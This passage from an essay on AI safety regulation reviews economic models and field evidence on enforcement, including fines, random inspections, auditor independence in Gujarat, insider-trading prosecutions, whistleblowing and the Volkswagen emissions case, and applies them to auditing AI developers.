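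A law can also cover only some of the companies in a supply chain. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. As a simple example, suppose each unit of safety in the finished product earns each company $1 million, and adding x units costs a company $x² million. With no regulation, each company adds half a unit, so the product has one unit of safety in total.

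A new rule then requires the specialist, but not the developer, to make sure the product reaches 0.9. The developer stops adding safety, because the specialist will have to reach 0.9 regardless. The developer loses $100,000 of revenue but saves $250,000 in costs, and the product is less safe than before the rule.

Rules that apply to both companies can prevent this. If the developer must add at least 0.6 and the finished product must reach 1.2, each company makes $840,000, up from $750,000 without regulation. Each can afford to invest more in safety because it knows the other must do the same.

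### Giving regulators a reason to enforce

Sanctions require someone to catch and punish developers who cut corners, which the discussion so far has taken for granted. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models users, developers and regulators, who decide respectively whether to adopt AI, comply with safety rules and enforce those rules. In this evolutionary model, people copy the choices of others who are doing well. Developers do better by complying if the penalty, multiplied by the share of users who adopt AI and the share of regulators who enforce the rules, is more than the cost of complying. With a penalty of 1.5 and a cost of 0.5, this requires more than a third of regulators to enforce the rules, even if every user adopts AI.

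In the basic version, regulators always do better by not enforcing, however large the penalty. This follows from the assumption that enforcement costs them something and brings them nothing. That assumption seems to fit a private auditor that gets paid regardless of quality better than a public agency with a legal mission. Paying regulators a reward for each unsafe developer they catch can help, but it can also produce a cycle. Enforcement makes developers careful, regulators then have nobody to catch and stop enforcing, and developers go back to cutting corners.

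A steadier solution is for users to adopt AI only if the regulator has a good record. In the model, regulators get funding only when people adopt AI, so they then have to enforce the rules to keep it. This fails if enforcement is too expensive, for example if it costs 5 and the funding is only 4. Users can then end up avoiding AI that would have benefited them, without getting reliably safer AI in return. In a more recent model, from *Trust or Check?* (2026), developers can shift more and more risk onto users who trust them fully and stop checking.

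### When a rule does more harm than good

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) used another evolutionary model in *To regulate or not* to study when rules against cutting corners are worthwhile. A developer that cuts corners works *s* times as fast as a careful one, but loses everything with probability *r*. The results below are for a race with a large prize that someone will win soon.

Two developers that both cut corners earn *s*(1 − *r*) times as much on average as two careful ones. The pair therefore earns more by being careful if *r* is above 1 − 1/*s*. But a careless developer beats a careful one to the prize, so careful behaviour spreads only if *r* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*). If cutting corners makes work 1.5 times as fast (*s* = 1.5), these thresholds are about 33% and 78%.

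Regulation helps between the two thresholds, 33% and 78%, where developers cut corners although they would all do better by being careful. Above 78%, it changes nothing because developers are careful anyway. Below 33%, it prevents some setbacks, but the lost speed outweighs that benefit. If the prize is a long way off, developers can be too careful, and closer monitoring then makes matters worse. With more competitors in a short race, regulation helps over a wider range.

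The model measures welfare by the developers' average payoffs, so these thresholds aren't a guide to how much risk the public should accept. With a 20% risk, for example, two developers that cut corners each earn 1.2 times what careful ones would. But if each setback also did more harm to outsiders than a careful developer earns, society as a whole would be better off with careful developers. For a possible catastrophe, the acceptable risk would be far below 33%.

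A regulator may not know how risky a technology is until people are using it. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) suggests letting developers choose whether to make a binding promise to be careful, and punishing only those that break it. The promise takes effect only if both developers make it. In the original two-developer game, with a sanction of 2 for breaking the promise, both would sign and get 3. If one refused, neither would be bound, and both would cut corners and get 1. Where the risk is low and everyone gains from speed, developers can decline to sign.

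Deception law also punishes companies for breaking promises, but an ordinary safety promise binds a company whether or not its rivals have made one. A developer that promised to be careful could receive a payoff of 0 while a rival that made no promise received 4. This gives careful developers a reason to make their promises conditional on each other's, which can put them at risk of violating competition law.

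### Competition law

In an appendix, Brundage and colleagues explain that American courts treat some agreements between competitors as illegal in themselves, including direct limits on output. For other agreements, the courts weigh the effects on competition under the "rule of reason". In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected any defence based on the idea that "competition itself is unreasonable".

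Courts have good reason to be suspicious of agreements between competitors. In the two-developer game, agreeing to be careful raises each company's profit from 1 to 3, and a cartel also raises profits, by limiting competition. Brundage and colleagues say that making claims verifiable should not become a cover for harming consumers, but they note that competition authorities recognise benefits from some cooperation, such as sharing know-how.

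Felstead considers an agreed pause in development the riskiest kind of cooperation, because a court might treat it as a limit on output. The commitments, checks and penalties that would make a pause credible would also help prove that the companies had made an illegal agreement. Separate contracts between each company and the same auditor would be easier to defend, though some risk would remain. A company that paused on its own would run little legal risk, but its competitors could overtake it.

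Fear of antitrust law may also discourage cooperation that courts would allow. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, reports that employees at leading developers often cite their lawyers' antitrust concerns as a central reason for not collaborating more. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidance on collaboration between competitors in late 2024.

In September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the plaintiffs rely on press reports and executives' public statements and do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that some safety discussions would need a narrow antitrust waiver. OpenAI's chief executive,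 Sam Altman, then said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for one. The plaintiffs cite these statements as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead.

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July by Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks, would clarify how antitrust law applies to sharing information about the risks of frontier models. According to the legislation tracker PRIA, the bill would also protect agreements to delay or limit AI if the companies notified the Justice Department in writing. Critics suspect the companies want protection from competition. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. The Trump administration called it "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

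Felstead would prefer a law requiring developers to stop when their models reach specified capability levels, although he thinks Congress is unlikely to pass one soon. Companies that stopped because the law required it would not be conspiring with each other. Such a law could also bind a developer that would never have signed an agreement.

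## What experiments on fines, inspections and auditors found

Economists have tested several of these ideas in experiments on students, parents, taxpayers and factories, but not on AI developers. The theory so far has mostly assumed that companies are honest only when dishonesty would leave them worse off. People also have other reasons to be honest, and a weak law might undermine those reasons while adding little incentive of its own.

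### When a sanction displaces good will

*More Order with Less Law* (Bohnet, Frey and Huck, 2001) tested this possibility on 154 students at Harvard and the University of California, Berkeley, who played in pairs in roles resembling a client and a contractor. If the client offered no deal, each player got 50 cents. If the client offered one and the contractor honoured it, each got $1.50. If the contractor broke the deal, a random draw stood in for a court. If the contractor lost the draw, the client got $1.50 and the contractor $1.20. Otherwise, the client got 20 cents and the contractor $2.50.

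The researchers set the chance of enforcement at 10%, 50% or 90%. The table shows players' expected payoffs from a broken deal and the combined results from the first three rounds of the five sessions in which players changed partners every round.

| Chance of enforcement | Contractor's expected payoff from breaking a deal | Client's expected payoff from a broken deal | Deals offered | Deals honoured |
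|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2.37 | $0.33 | 41 of 81 | 21 of 41 |
| 50% | $1.85 | $0.85 | 78 of 84 | 25 of 78 |
| 90% | $1.33 | $1.37 | 42 of 42 | 36 of 42 |

When the chance of enforcement is 90%, even a selfish contractor earns more by honouring the deal. At 50%, a selfish contractor earns more by breaking it, but a client should still offer a deal, because the client gets 85 cents from dealing with a cheat and only 50 cents from making no deal. Clients therefore have no reason to avoid cheats, who get as much business as honest contractors and earn more from each deal. At 10%, a client loses money by dealing with a cheat, so clients have a reason to look for honest contractors. Bohnet and colleagues predicted that people would gradually adopt whichever attitude earned them more, so honesty would spread at 10% and decline at 50%.

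After three rounds, the researchers set the chance at 10% for everyone and ran six more. Contractors honoured 12 of 29 deals in the fourth round and 26 of 34 in the ninth. Of the 69 contractors, 33 switched from breaking deals to honouring them and never switched back. Money cannot explain the switch, because breaking a deal still paid much more.

Under weak enforcement, however, many clients refused to deal, and in one session nobody offered a deal in the third round. Even in the last round, clients offered only 34 of 69 possible deals, and players completed 38% of the possible total, compared with 86% under strong enforcement. Bohnet and colleagues concluded that weak enforcement can eventually do as well as strong enforcement, but no group with changing partners reached 86% in any round when the chance of enforcement was 10%.

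The prediction also depends on clients being able to tell at least roughly who is honest. An appendix to the paper shows that if clients' information is poor enough, cheats do better than honest contractors under weak enforcement too. The market for AI seems closer to this case, because buyers have trouble telling a careful developer from a careless one. A weak law would then fail to deter careless developers, and customers could not make up for it by choosing careful ones.

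In a separate session, eight pairs stayed together for all nine rounds, with enforcement at 10% from the fourth round on. All eight completed their deals in the eighth round, but no client offered a deal in the ninth, when there was no future business to protect. Reputation might likewise stop restraining a developer that expected one more release to put it permanently ahead.

Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, found that a small fine can increase the behaviour it punishes. They counted late pickups at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, over 20 weeks. From the fifth week, six randomly selected centres charged parents 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for arriving at least ten minutes late. These centres each averaged 8 late pickups a week before the fine, about 16 while it applied, and almost 19 in the four weeks after they dropped it. At the four centres that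 never had a fine, the average fell from 10 to about 8.

One explanation is that the fine gave parents information. Their contract did not mention lateness, so a parent who was often late might have feared something drastic, such as the centre expelling the child. The fine suggested that nothing worse than a small charge would happen, and parents still knew this after the fine was removed. Another is that parents had felt they shouldn't take advantage of the teachers' kindness, until the fine turned the extra time into something they could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini could not tell which explanation was right.

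The information explanation applies more readily to companies. A developer may worry about how courts, customers and politicians would react if it skipped a safety test. A statute with a maximum fine of $1 million could reassure it that skipping the test would cost little even at worst, but only if the statute replaces those other consequences. If customers can still sue and officials can still bring a deception case, the developer learns much less from the statute.

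Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would reduce lateness. When a French city later fined late parents, lateness did not increase as it had in Haifa. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the city could ultimately exclude a child. For an AI developer, the nearest equivalents would be a fine based on turnover and an order to withdraw a model. The Haifa study is also small, and the parents in it knew the centre would notice every late pickup, whereas a developer that skips a test has a fair chance of not being caught.

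### Random inspections and tax audits

Regulators often inspect workplaces that have had accidents or complaints, so comparing inspected workplaces with others can make inspections look harmful. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, avoided this problem by studying inspections that California had assigned at random. They compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not inspected.

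In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) reported that the inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no effect on jobs, wages, sales, credit ratings or firms' ability to stay in business. This is good evidence that enforcement can make companies more careful at little cost to them. It doesn't show which part of an inspection reduced injuries, since inspectors can point out hazards, order repairs and impose fines, and some managers may become more attentive to safety after a visit.

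The California study measured how safe workplaces were, not whether employers told the truth about them. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2010) measured truthfulness directly, using tax returns. The Danish tax authorities took a representative sample of more than 40,000 people, thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the rest. The next year they sent randomly chosen people in both halves letters threatening an audit.

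Kleven and colleagues found that Danish taxpayers failed to report only 0.3% of the income that third parties, such as employers, also reported to the authorities. For income that only the taxpayer reported, the figure was 37%. Third parties reported 95% of all income, so these figures imply that roughly 2% went unreported overall. The National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, attributes the low overall rate more to the difficulty of cheating under third-party reporting than to moral reluctance.

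Nobody assigned people at random to have an employer report their income, so part of the gap might reflect other differences, such as those between employees and the self-employed. The evidence on audits doesn't have this weakness. People who had been audited reported substantially more of their income the following year. The letters also increased reported income, especially when they stated a higher chance of an audit. As in Becker's theory, people responded to their perceived chance of getting caught. A regulator can therefore change that perception without first conducting more audits, although the effect would presumably fade if the audits never came.

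Most evidence about AI safety is held by the developer, so it resembles income that only the taxpayer reports. A few facts are also recorded elsewhere. A cloud company knows how much computing power it supplied for training a model, and a business customer knows when a model failed in its own product. A law could require them to report what they know, as Danish employers do. However, a cloud company that has also invested in the developer would be less independent than an employer. No outside company automatically holds a copy of the developer's internal test results, so someone has to inspect those at the developer.

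### Who should choose and pay the auditor

An outside auditor can inspect a company, but a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can stop hiring one that reports bad news. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat. The problem is relevant to any law that requires outside audits of AI developers, as Illinois's will from 2028.

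Since 1996, highly polluting factories in Gujarat had needed a yearly environmental audit. The factory hired and paid the auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and sent a report to the factory and the state regulator. The rules were strict on paper. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years, and no audit firm could work for the same factory for more than three years in a row. Auditors could lose their certification for filing a false report, and factories that broke pollution rules could face closure.

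Everyone involved nevertheless told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one at a typical textile factory would have cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently skipping measurements and making up the numbers. The regulator believed the reports were useless, so it gave them little more than a formal review.

The experiment covered 473 factories around Gujarat's two largest cities. About half, chosen at random, stayed under the old system. For the others, the researchers and the regulator changed the audits in four ways:

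1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work and a modest profit. The factory paid nothing, so it could not make payment depend on the result.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings. They arrived unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. Auditors knew the odds of a re-check but not where one would happen.
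4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average stayed at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of factories under the old system, without warning their auditors. The auditors had reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in smoke, a common air pollutant. The re-checks found that 59% did. The auditors had put 73% of factories between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, but only 19% of the re-checks fell in that range. A reading just below the limit was convenient because it kept the factory out of trouble without looking suspiciously low.

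Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this to roughly 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported readings within the limit 18 percentage points less often under the new one. So the improvement did not come only from replacing dishonest auditors.

About six months after the last audit visits, factories under the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, almost entirely because the dirtiest factories had cleaned up. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance.

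The way the regulator responded to violations probably explains this pattern. When its inspectors found pollution less than 1.5 times the limit, fewer than 10% of its responses were threats of closure or orders to cut off the electricity. When they found pollution more than ten times the limit, over 70% were. A factory slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report, so it had little reason to spend money on cleaning up. Better audits gave the regulator more accurate information, but factories changed their behaviour only where they could expect a serious penalty.

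Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, they could not measure how much each one mattered. Reported pollution at the factories under the new system rose sharply when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but this before-and-after comparison was not randomised. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on each other. An auditor who was paid more but never re-checked could take the money without reporting accurately, and one who was re-checked but still needed the factory's business would still have a reason to be lenient.

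The new system did not eliminate false reports, and about 30% of factories in both groups filed no audit report in a given year. The researchers warn that two years may be too short to reveal some problems, such as re-checkers beginning to collude with auditors. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of about $7,300, but this estimate relies on strong assumptions about the damage pollution does.

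### Why extra inspections did less

The same researchers ran another experiment with the regulator in Gujarat at the same time. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that doubling the rate of inspections at randomly chosen factories raised compliance only slightly.

An earlier version of the paper, by Duflo and colleagues (2014), reported that these factories were more than twice as likely as others to be inspected and cited for breaking pollution standards. But the regulator was no more likely to find extreme polluters, which were the ones it punished heavily. Counting only inspections and citations would have made the programme look like a success.

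The regulator was already choosing its targets carefully. Half the factories got less than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be the dirtiest might get ten. Duflo and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate that inspecting the factories the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections. They also found that the regulator had poor information about pollution, so it could have done better with good monitoring.

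Random inspections worked better in California than in Gujarat. One likely reason is that the California study compared inspected workplaces with uninspected ones, whereas many of the Gujarat factories were already getting visits, and an extra visit probably adds less than the first. Random visits in Gujarat also went mostly to factories that were unlikely to face a severe penalty.

Even so, a regulator that checks only the companies it suspects learns little about whether the others are telling the truth. The random re-checks in Gujarat, by contrast, showed how often auditors were wrong across the whole system. An AI regulator could therefore aim most of its inspections at the models it is most concerned about and also inspect a smaller random sample to find out how far it can trust developers' reports in general.

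### From factories to AI developers

These field trials could detect modest effects because they covered hundreds of firms or thousands of taxpayers, and because injuries, income and smoke are fairly easy to measure. Only a few companies develop frontier models. Suppose six developers each have one serious incident a year, and inspections reduce incidents by 9%, as they reduced injuries in California. The yearly total would fall from 6 to about 5.5, and it would take many years to distinguish that drop from chance. A randomised trial comparing developers under different laws is therefore unlikely to show much, even if a government were willing to run one.

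A regulator could still choose at random which of each company's results to check. If a developer reported the results of 200 tests, an outside laboratory could repeat a random 40 of them, selected only after the report was filed. This would show how often the reported results were wrong and give the developer a reason to report all 200 honestly. It would not show how the developer would have behaved without the re-checks, because its decisions are likely to affect all 200 results.

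Re-checks also require agreement about what to measure and how. In Gujarat, the limit for particles in smoke was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and auditors and re-checkers used the same equipment and procedures. Repeating a published benchmark comes close to this if the laboratory has the same version of the model and the same settings. But two competent, honest laboratories testing a claim that a model has no hidden objectives might disagree because they used different methods. Paying auditors to match the re-checks would then reward them for choosing the re-checkers' method, whether or not it was good.

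Factories also knew when an auditor was coming, so they could turn on their pollution controls for the day. The researchers thought this was, if anything, more likely under the new system. A developer could similarly prepare an unusually cautious version of its model for an audit. Auditors would need to test the version that customers use, at times the developer could not predict.

Assigning auditors at random is harder when few people are qualified and each needs months to understand a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need time to learn about a company first, as in financial auditing. They expect auditors in a market with few firms to care more about their reputations, but say recent American experience shows this is not enough to keep reports reliable without a regulator. An auditor in a small field is also more likely to have worked for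 the developer or to hope to.

Auditors paid by the companies they audit have a conflict of interest regardless of how many companies there are or how easy their claims are to measure. An auditor whose income depends on one large developer has at least as much reason to please its client as an auditor with many factories to choose from. Governments could collect a fee from every developer and pay auditors from a common fund, which would be simpler than agreeing on how to measure safety. But the Gujarat trial tested a common fund only together with assigned auditors and re-checks, so it gives little indication of how well a fund would work alone.

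## What studies of other regulated industries found

Most evidence on enforcement is observational. Researchers compare countries, US states or companies that happened to face different laws, or follow them as the law changes. This lets them study fraud and pollution across whole economies and over decades. But a government that starts enforcing one law has often decided to improve other things too, so researchers have to work out which change made the difference.

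### Passing a law and using it

Insider trading means buying or selling a company's shares using information that the public doesn't have. Outside investors who expect insiders to cheat them will pay less for shares, so companies have to offer them a higher return, called the cost of equity. Distrust therefore raises the cost of equity for honest companies as well as dishonest ones.

*The World Price of Insider Trading* (Bhattacharya and Daouk, 2002) looked at all 103 countries that had stock markets. Of these, 87 had laws against insider trading, but only 38 had ever prosecuted anyone. After controlling for other influences, the study found that the cost of equity did not change when a country introduced a law but fell significantly after the first prosecution. The Economist's *The cost of inequity* (2000), an article about an early version of the paper, put the average reduction at 5%.

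This is unusually direct evidence that enforcing a law matters more than having one, but the measurements are rough. A country counted as enforcing its law from its first prosecution, even if no others followed. The early version also measured the cost of equity by the average return investors actually received. This is a common method, but if investors suddenly accept lower returns, share prices rise and actual returns go up for a while, even though the cost of equity has fallen.

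A bigger problem is that first prosecutions may coincide with other reforms. A government that spends more on its courts might start catching inside traders and also protect property better, and investors might be responding mostly to the better property protection. Bhattacharya and Daouk (2009), in *When No Law is Better Than a Good Law*, accepted that their earlier tests had not corrected for this. They reanalysed the share-price data from 55 countries with a method that accounts for how corruption, the quality of the bureaucracy and past returns affect whether a country passes or enforces a law. Countries were more likely to pass laws and to enforce them when law and order or the bureaucracy was improving. Even after correcting for this, the study found that the cost of equity fell where countries enforced the law.

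In emerging markets, the cost of equity rose when a country passed a law but did not enforce it. The researchers' explanation is that some people obey an unenforced law out of principle or caution, which leaves more profit for those who break it. This resembles the case of a law that binds only one of two developers and leaves that developer worse off than no law would. The argument applies only where breaking the rule protects the person who breaks it as well as hurting others. Ordinary pollution doesn't meet that condition, but skipping safety tests would if it stops a developer from falling behind.

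The evidence that unenforced laws do harm is weaker than the evidence that enforced ones help. Unenforced laws had no significant effect on the cost of equity in developed countries. The researchers also used several measures to identify countries where many people would ignore such a law. Results using corruption and capital controls were similar to those from the emerging-market comparison, but results using foreign ownership, shareholder protection and trust were not significant.

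A law's wording may have little to do with its enforcement. According to Bhattacharya and Daouk, Pakistan's insider trading rule clearly barred people connected with a company from trading on its unpublished price-sensitive information, but nobody had enforced it by the end of 1998. The main US rule does not contain the phrase "insider trading", yet the US was the first country to prosecute anyone for it.

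*Insider trading laws and stock price informativeness*, which covers 48 countries from 1980 to 2003, found more mixed effects from a country's first prosecution. Share prices afterwards reflected more information about individual companies, but mainly in developed markets. Emerging markets showed no significant change, because insiders had been supplying much of the information through their trades. Enforcement there did make some private information public, which lowered the cost of equity.

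Enforcement may also deter smaller offences first. *Legal risk and insider trading* (2024) uses records of 530 investigations by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. When expected penalties rose, insiders traded less aggressively and concentrated on their most valuable tips. Becker's theory predicts this, since a penalty that outweighs a small gain may not outweigh a large one. An AI developer would probably gain most from a false safety claim just before a major release.

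### The same rules under different regulators

The European Union gave its member countries two common sets of rules, one on market abuse and one on what listed companies must disclose. The countries brought the rules into force at different times, so Christensen, Hail and Leuz (2016) could separate the rules' effects from general market movements. Leuz (2011), in *Capital-Market Effects of Securities Regulation*, summarised an early version of the study, which found that shares became easier to trade and companies' cost of capital fell, though the evidence on trading was stronger.

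The improvement was larger in countries that already had good regulation and strong securities regulators. Stricter enforcement of the new rules also helped, but mostly in countries whose regulators were already well staffed. The common rules therefore did not help weaker countries catch up. Leuz points out that whatever had limited regulation in the past probably still limited it when the new rules arrived.

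It is hard to tell how much of this the regulators themselves achieved. Countries with strong regulators also tend to have good courts, experienced lawyers and a financial press, any of which could make a new rule work better. Governments also chose when the rules took effect, and may have introduced other reforms at the same time. The study measured benefits but not costs, so it doesn't show whether the rules were worthwhile overall.

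If AI rules work the same way, a safety claim made under the AI Act will deserve more trust where the responsible regulator is already good at enforcement. This is an argument for having the European Commission rather than national authorities supervise general-purpose AI models, though the Commission is new to this work too.

An effective regulator may still be unable to get evidence from another country. *The Influence of Cross-Border Cooperation on Equity Market Liquidity* (2018) examines an agreement between securities regulators to cooperate on enforcement. It reports that market liquidity, the ease of trading shares, improved by about 7% to 13% for shares with no link to foreign markets, and by a further 18% to 25% for shares listed outside the company's home country. Better cooperation between regulators would explain why foreign-listed shares improved more, while any other market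 reforms that countries made when they joined would not obviously do so.

### How one fine affects other companies

Share prices show what investors expect, which may differ from how companies behave. Paper mills' behavior can be measured more directly, because US law requires large mills to report their water pollution every month. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, studied 217 mills from 1988 to 1996. The mills committed 423 violations, but state and federal regulators issued only 24 fines for them, averaging $48,000 per fine, or about $2,700 per violation.

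Shimshack and Ward found that in the year after a mill was fined, violations across the state fell by about two thirds. For a state with ten mills, that would mean a drop from just over two violations a year to fewer than one. Other mills improved almost as much as the one that was fined. Shimshack and Ward think mills are unsure how tough their regulator is and learn from what happens to their neighbours. In the second year, the reduction was only about 27%.

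Formal warnings and orders that cost the mill nothing had no detectable effect. An extra inspection reduced violations, but by much less than an extra fine. Regulators already inspected each mill about once a year, so this result doesn't mean they could have stopped inspecting. In *When and Why Do Plants Comply?*, Gray and Shadbegian (2005) found that mills owned by larger companies responded less to inspections and more to other enforcement actions. Most frontier developers are large companies, so inspections without penalties might have little effect on them too.

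Regulators might issue fines after unusually bad periods that would have ended anyway. Shimshack and Ward found that such periods lasted at most about three months, whereas fines came on average more than five months after the violation. They also controlled for inspections and lasting differences between states. They could not rule out every other change, such as a new state government that made it known it would be strict and then issued a fine.

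Another possibility is that mills responded to fines by hiding violations. The mills reported their own pollution figures. If they routinely hid violations, they would probably have reported more when an inspector was there to see the true figures, and they did not. But inspectors had to discuss their plans with managers first, so a mill could have cleaned up for the visit.

The penalties for lying are perhaps a better reason to believe companies' pollution figures. A company pays the fine for polluting, but an employee who deliberately falsifies a report can go to prison. An AI law could punish false test reports the same way, so that the people who sign them risk more by lying than by reporting a breach.

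A first fine under an AI law could have a similarly wide effect, since there are few frontier developers and they watch each other closely. But mill managers could easily see what a neighbouring mill had done wrong, because its permit set numerical limits. If a regulator fined a developer for failing to take "reasonable" precautions, or settled without explaining the case, competitors would learn that the regulator was willing to act but not what they had to change.

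### Inspecting the auditors

After several accounting scandals, the US set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. The board is also responsible for inspecting foreign auditors of US-listed companies, but some foreign governments have refused to let it in. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, used these refusals to compare auditors the board could inspect with those it couldn't.

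Lamoreaux found that auditors open to foreign inspection did better work. They were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. This was true both in countries with their own audit regulator and in countries without one. However, governments that keep out foreign inspectors may differ in other ways that affect audits, such as how much secrecy they allow companies.

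Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, studied companies in 55 countries that were not listed in the US but used auditors registered with the PCAOB. A first inspection improved these audits too, beyond any effect of the threat of inspection. Since the companies had no US listing, the auditors most likely changed how they worked for all their clients.

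The Gujarat trial could not show whether re-checks alone would have helped. In the PCAOB studies, companies still chose and paid their auditors, so inspection seems able to improve audits despite that conflict of interest, though it may not improve them enough.

Readers may also trust a company's figures more once they know that someone inspects its auditor. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015), in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, tested this by measuring how strongly share prices reacted to surprising earnings. The reaction grew after inspections began. Inspections started at different times for different companies, depending on their auditor and when their financial year ended, so a general change in the stock market probably doesn't explain the result. Investors evidently found the figures more credible, although a price reaction can't show whether the figures had become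 more reliable.

### Whether liability keeps companies quiet

A company that fears lawsuits might stop publishing anything that could later look misleading. Economists have tested this using a change in the rules for derivative lawsuits, in which shareholders sue a company's managers on the company's behalf. Between 1989 and 2005, 23 US states passed "universal demand" laws, which require shareholders to ask the board of directors to sue before they do so themselves. These lawsuits usually accuse most of the directors, so the board normally refuses to sue, and judges typically accept its decision.

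Bourveau, Lou and Wang (2018), in *Shareholder litigation and corporate disclosure*, found that companies issued more earnings forecasts, made more voluntary filings and wrote longer discussions of their results once these laws applied to them. They published more good and bad news, and their forecast errors shrank. The effect was stronger for companies whose future was hard to predict, since they had been most at risk of publishing a forecast that later looked misleading.

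AI developers are in a similar position. A developer can report yesterday's test score fairly safely, but an honest prediction that its safeguards will withstand next year's attacks may turn out wrong. Liability can also encourage disclosure. Bourveau and colleagues cite earlier research in which companies published bad news early to head off lawsuits. A law that punished developers for concealing known problems, but not for honest forecasts that turned out wrong, might therefore get more information from them than one that punished every mistake.

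Other studies of the same laws reached less reassuring conclusions. *Does Litigation Risk Deter Insider Trading?* (Agrawal, Adhikari and Sharma, 2025) found that insiders' trades became more profitable and that insiders sold more shares before disappointing earnings. *Shareholder Protection and the Cost of Capital* (Houston, Lin and Xie, 2018) found that companies' cost of capital rose and the quality of their information got worse. Companies can say more while investors trust them less, but Houston and colleagues also disagree with Bourveau and colleagues about whether the information itself improved.

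All of these studies assume that the laws made lawsuits less likely. Bourveau and colleagues cite an estimate that derivative lawsuits fell by a third. But *The need to validate exogenous shocks* (Donelson, Kettell and colleagues, 2022) found no meaningful effect on derivative lawsuits between 1996 and 2015, and no evidence of a change in voluntary disclosure. If that is right, the other findings must reflect chance or some other difference between the states. Some of the laws were already several years old in 1996, however, so the paper could have missed an early effect.

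Because the basic fact is in dispute, these laws are poor evidence either that liability silences companies or that it keeps them honest. They also concern only derivative suits, which mainly enforce managers' duties to their company. Investors who think a company has misled them can still bring a class action under federal securities law, which the state laws did not change. Such a class action is the closer parallel to a lawsuit over a false safety claim.

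### Employees who report misconduct

Employees are often the first to know that a company's claim is false. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, traced who exposed 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the SEC. In about four in five cases where the employee's name became public, the employee reported losing their job, resigning under pressure or having their duties changed.

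Rewards seem to make employees much more likely to expose fraud. The US False Claims Act lets someone who knows of a fraud against the government sue on its behalf and keep part of the money recovered. Health-care companies do a lot of business with the government, so their employees can often use this law. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% in other industries. Part of the gap may arise because ordinary staff can spot false medical bills more easily than false accounts. The study includes only frauds that somebody exposed, so it can't show how many went undetected in either group.

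*The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting and Tax Aggressiveness* (Wilde, 2017) found that after employees accused companies of wrongdoing, those companies misreported their finances less and avoided tax less aggressively than similar companies for at least two years. An accusation can also attract regulators and journalists or lead a company to replace its managers, so these later events may have contributed to the change.

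Employees could be even more important in AI, because outsiders can't check a developer's safety claims the way they can test a river for pollution. Someone who worked on a model's safety tests may be the only person able and willing to say that the company left out the bad results. Legal protection would make speaking up less risky, but the health-care figures suggest that a reward could bring more people forward.

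### Volkswagen's emissions tests

Volkswagen advertised its diesel cars in the US as clean and told regulators that the cars met the limits on nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. The law required each model to pass a laboratory test and receive a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before Volkswagen could sell it.

Volkswagen wrote software that recognised emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit, according to the EPA's September 2015 notice of violation. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research non-profit, had paid engineers at West Virginia University to measure a few diesel cars in normal driving. In 2014 the engineers reported that two Volkswagens were far over the limit. Californian and federal regulators investigated, and Volkswagen blamed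 technical problems for more than a year. It admitted using the software only when the regulators made clear that they would not certify its next diesel models.

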